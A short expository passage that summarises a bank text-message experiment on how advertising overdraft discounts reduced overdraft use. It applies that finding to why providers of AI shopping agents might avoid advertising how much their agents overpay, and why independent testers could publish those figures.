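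A company with better prices may not gain by advertising them. In *Unshrouding Effects on Demand for a Costly Addon*, Alan, Cemalclar and colleagues tested text messages on 108,000 customers of a Turkish bank that charged 60% interest on overdrafts. Messages offering a large discount on that rate reduced overdraft use, while messages that mentioned overdrafts but not their price increased it. The discount may have reminded people that overdrafts are expensive. Similarly, a provider that advertised "our agent overpays by only 2%" might discourage customers from using agents at all. An independent tester would not have that problem and could publish how much each agent pays above the market price for the same list of groceries.
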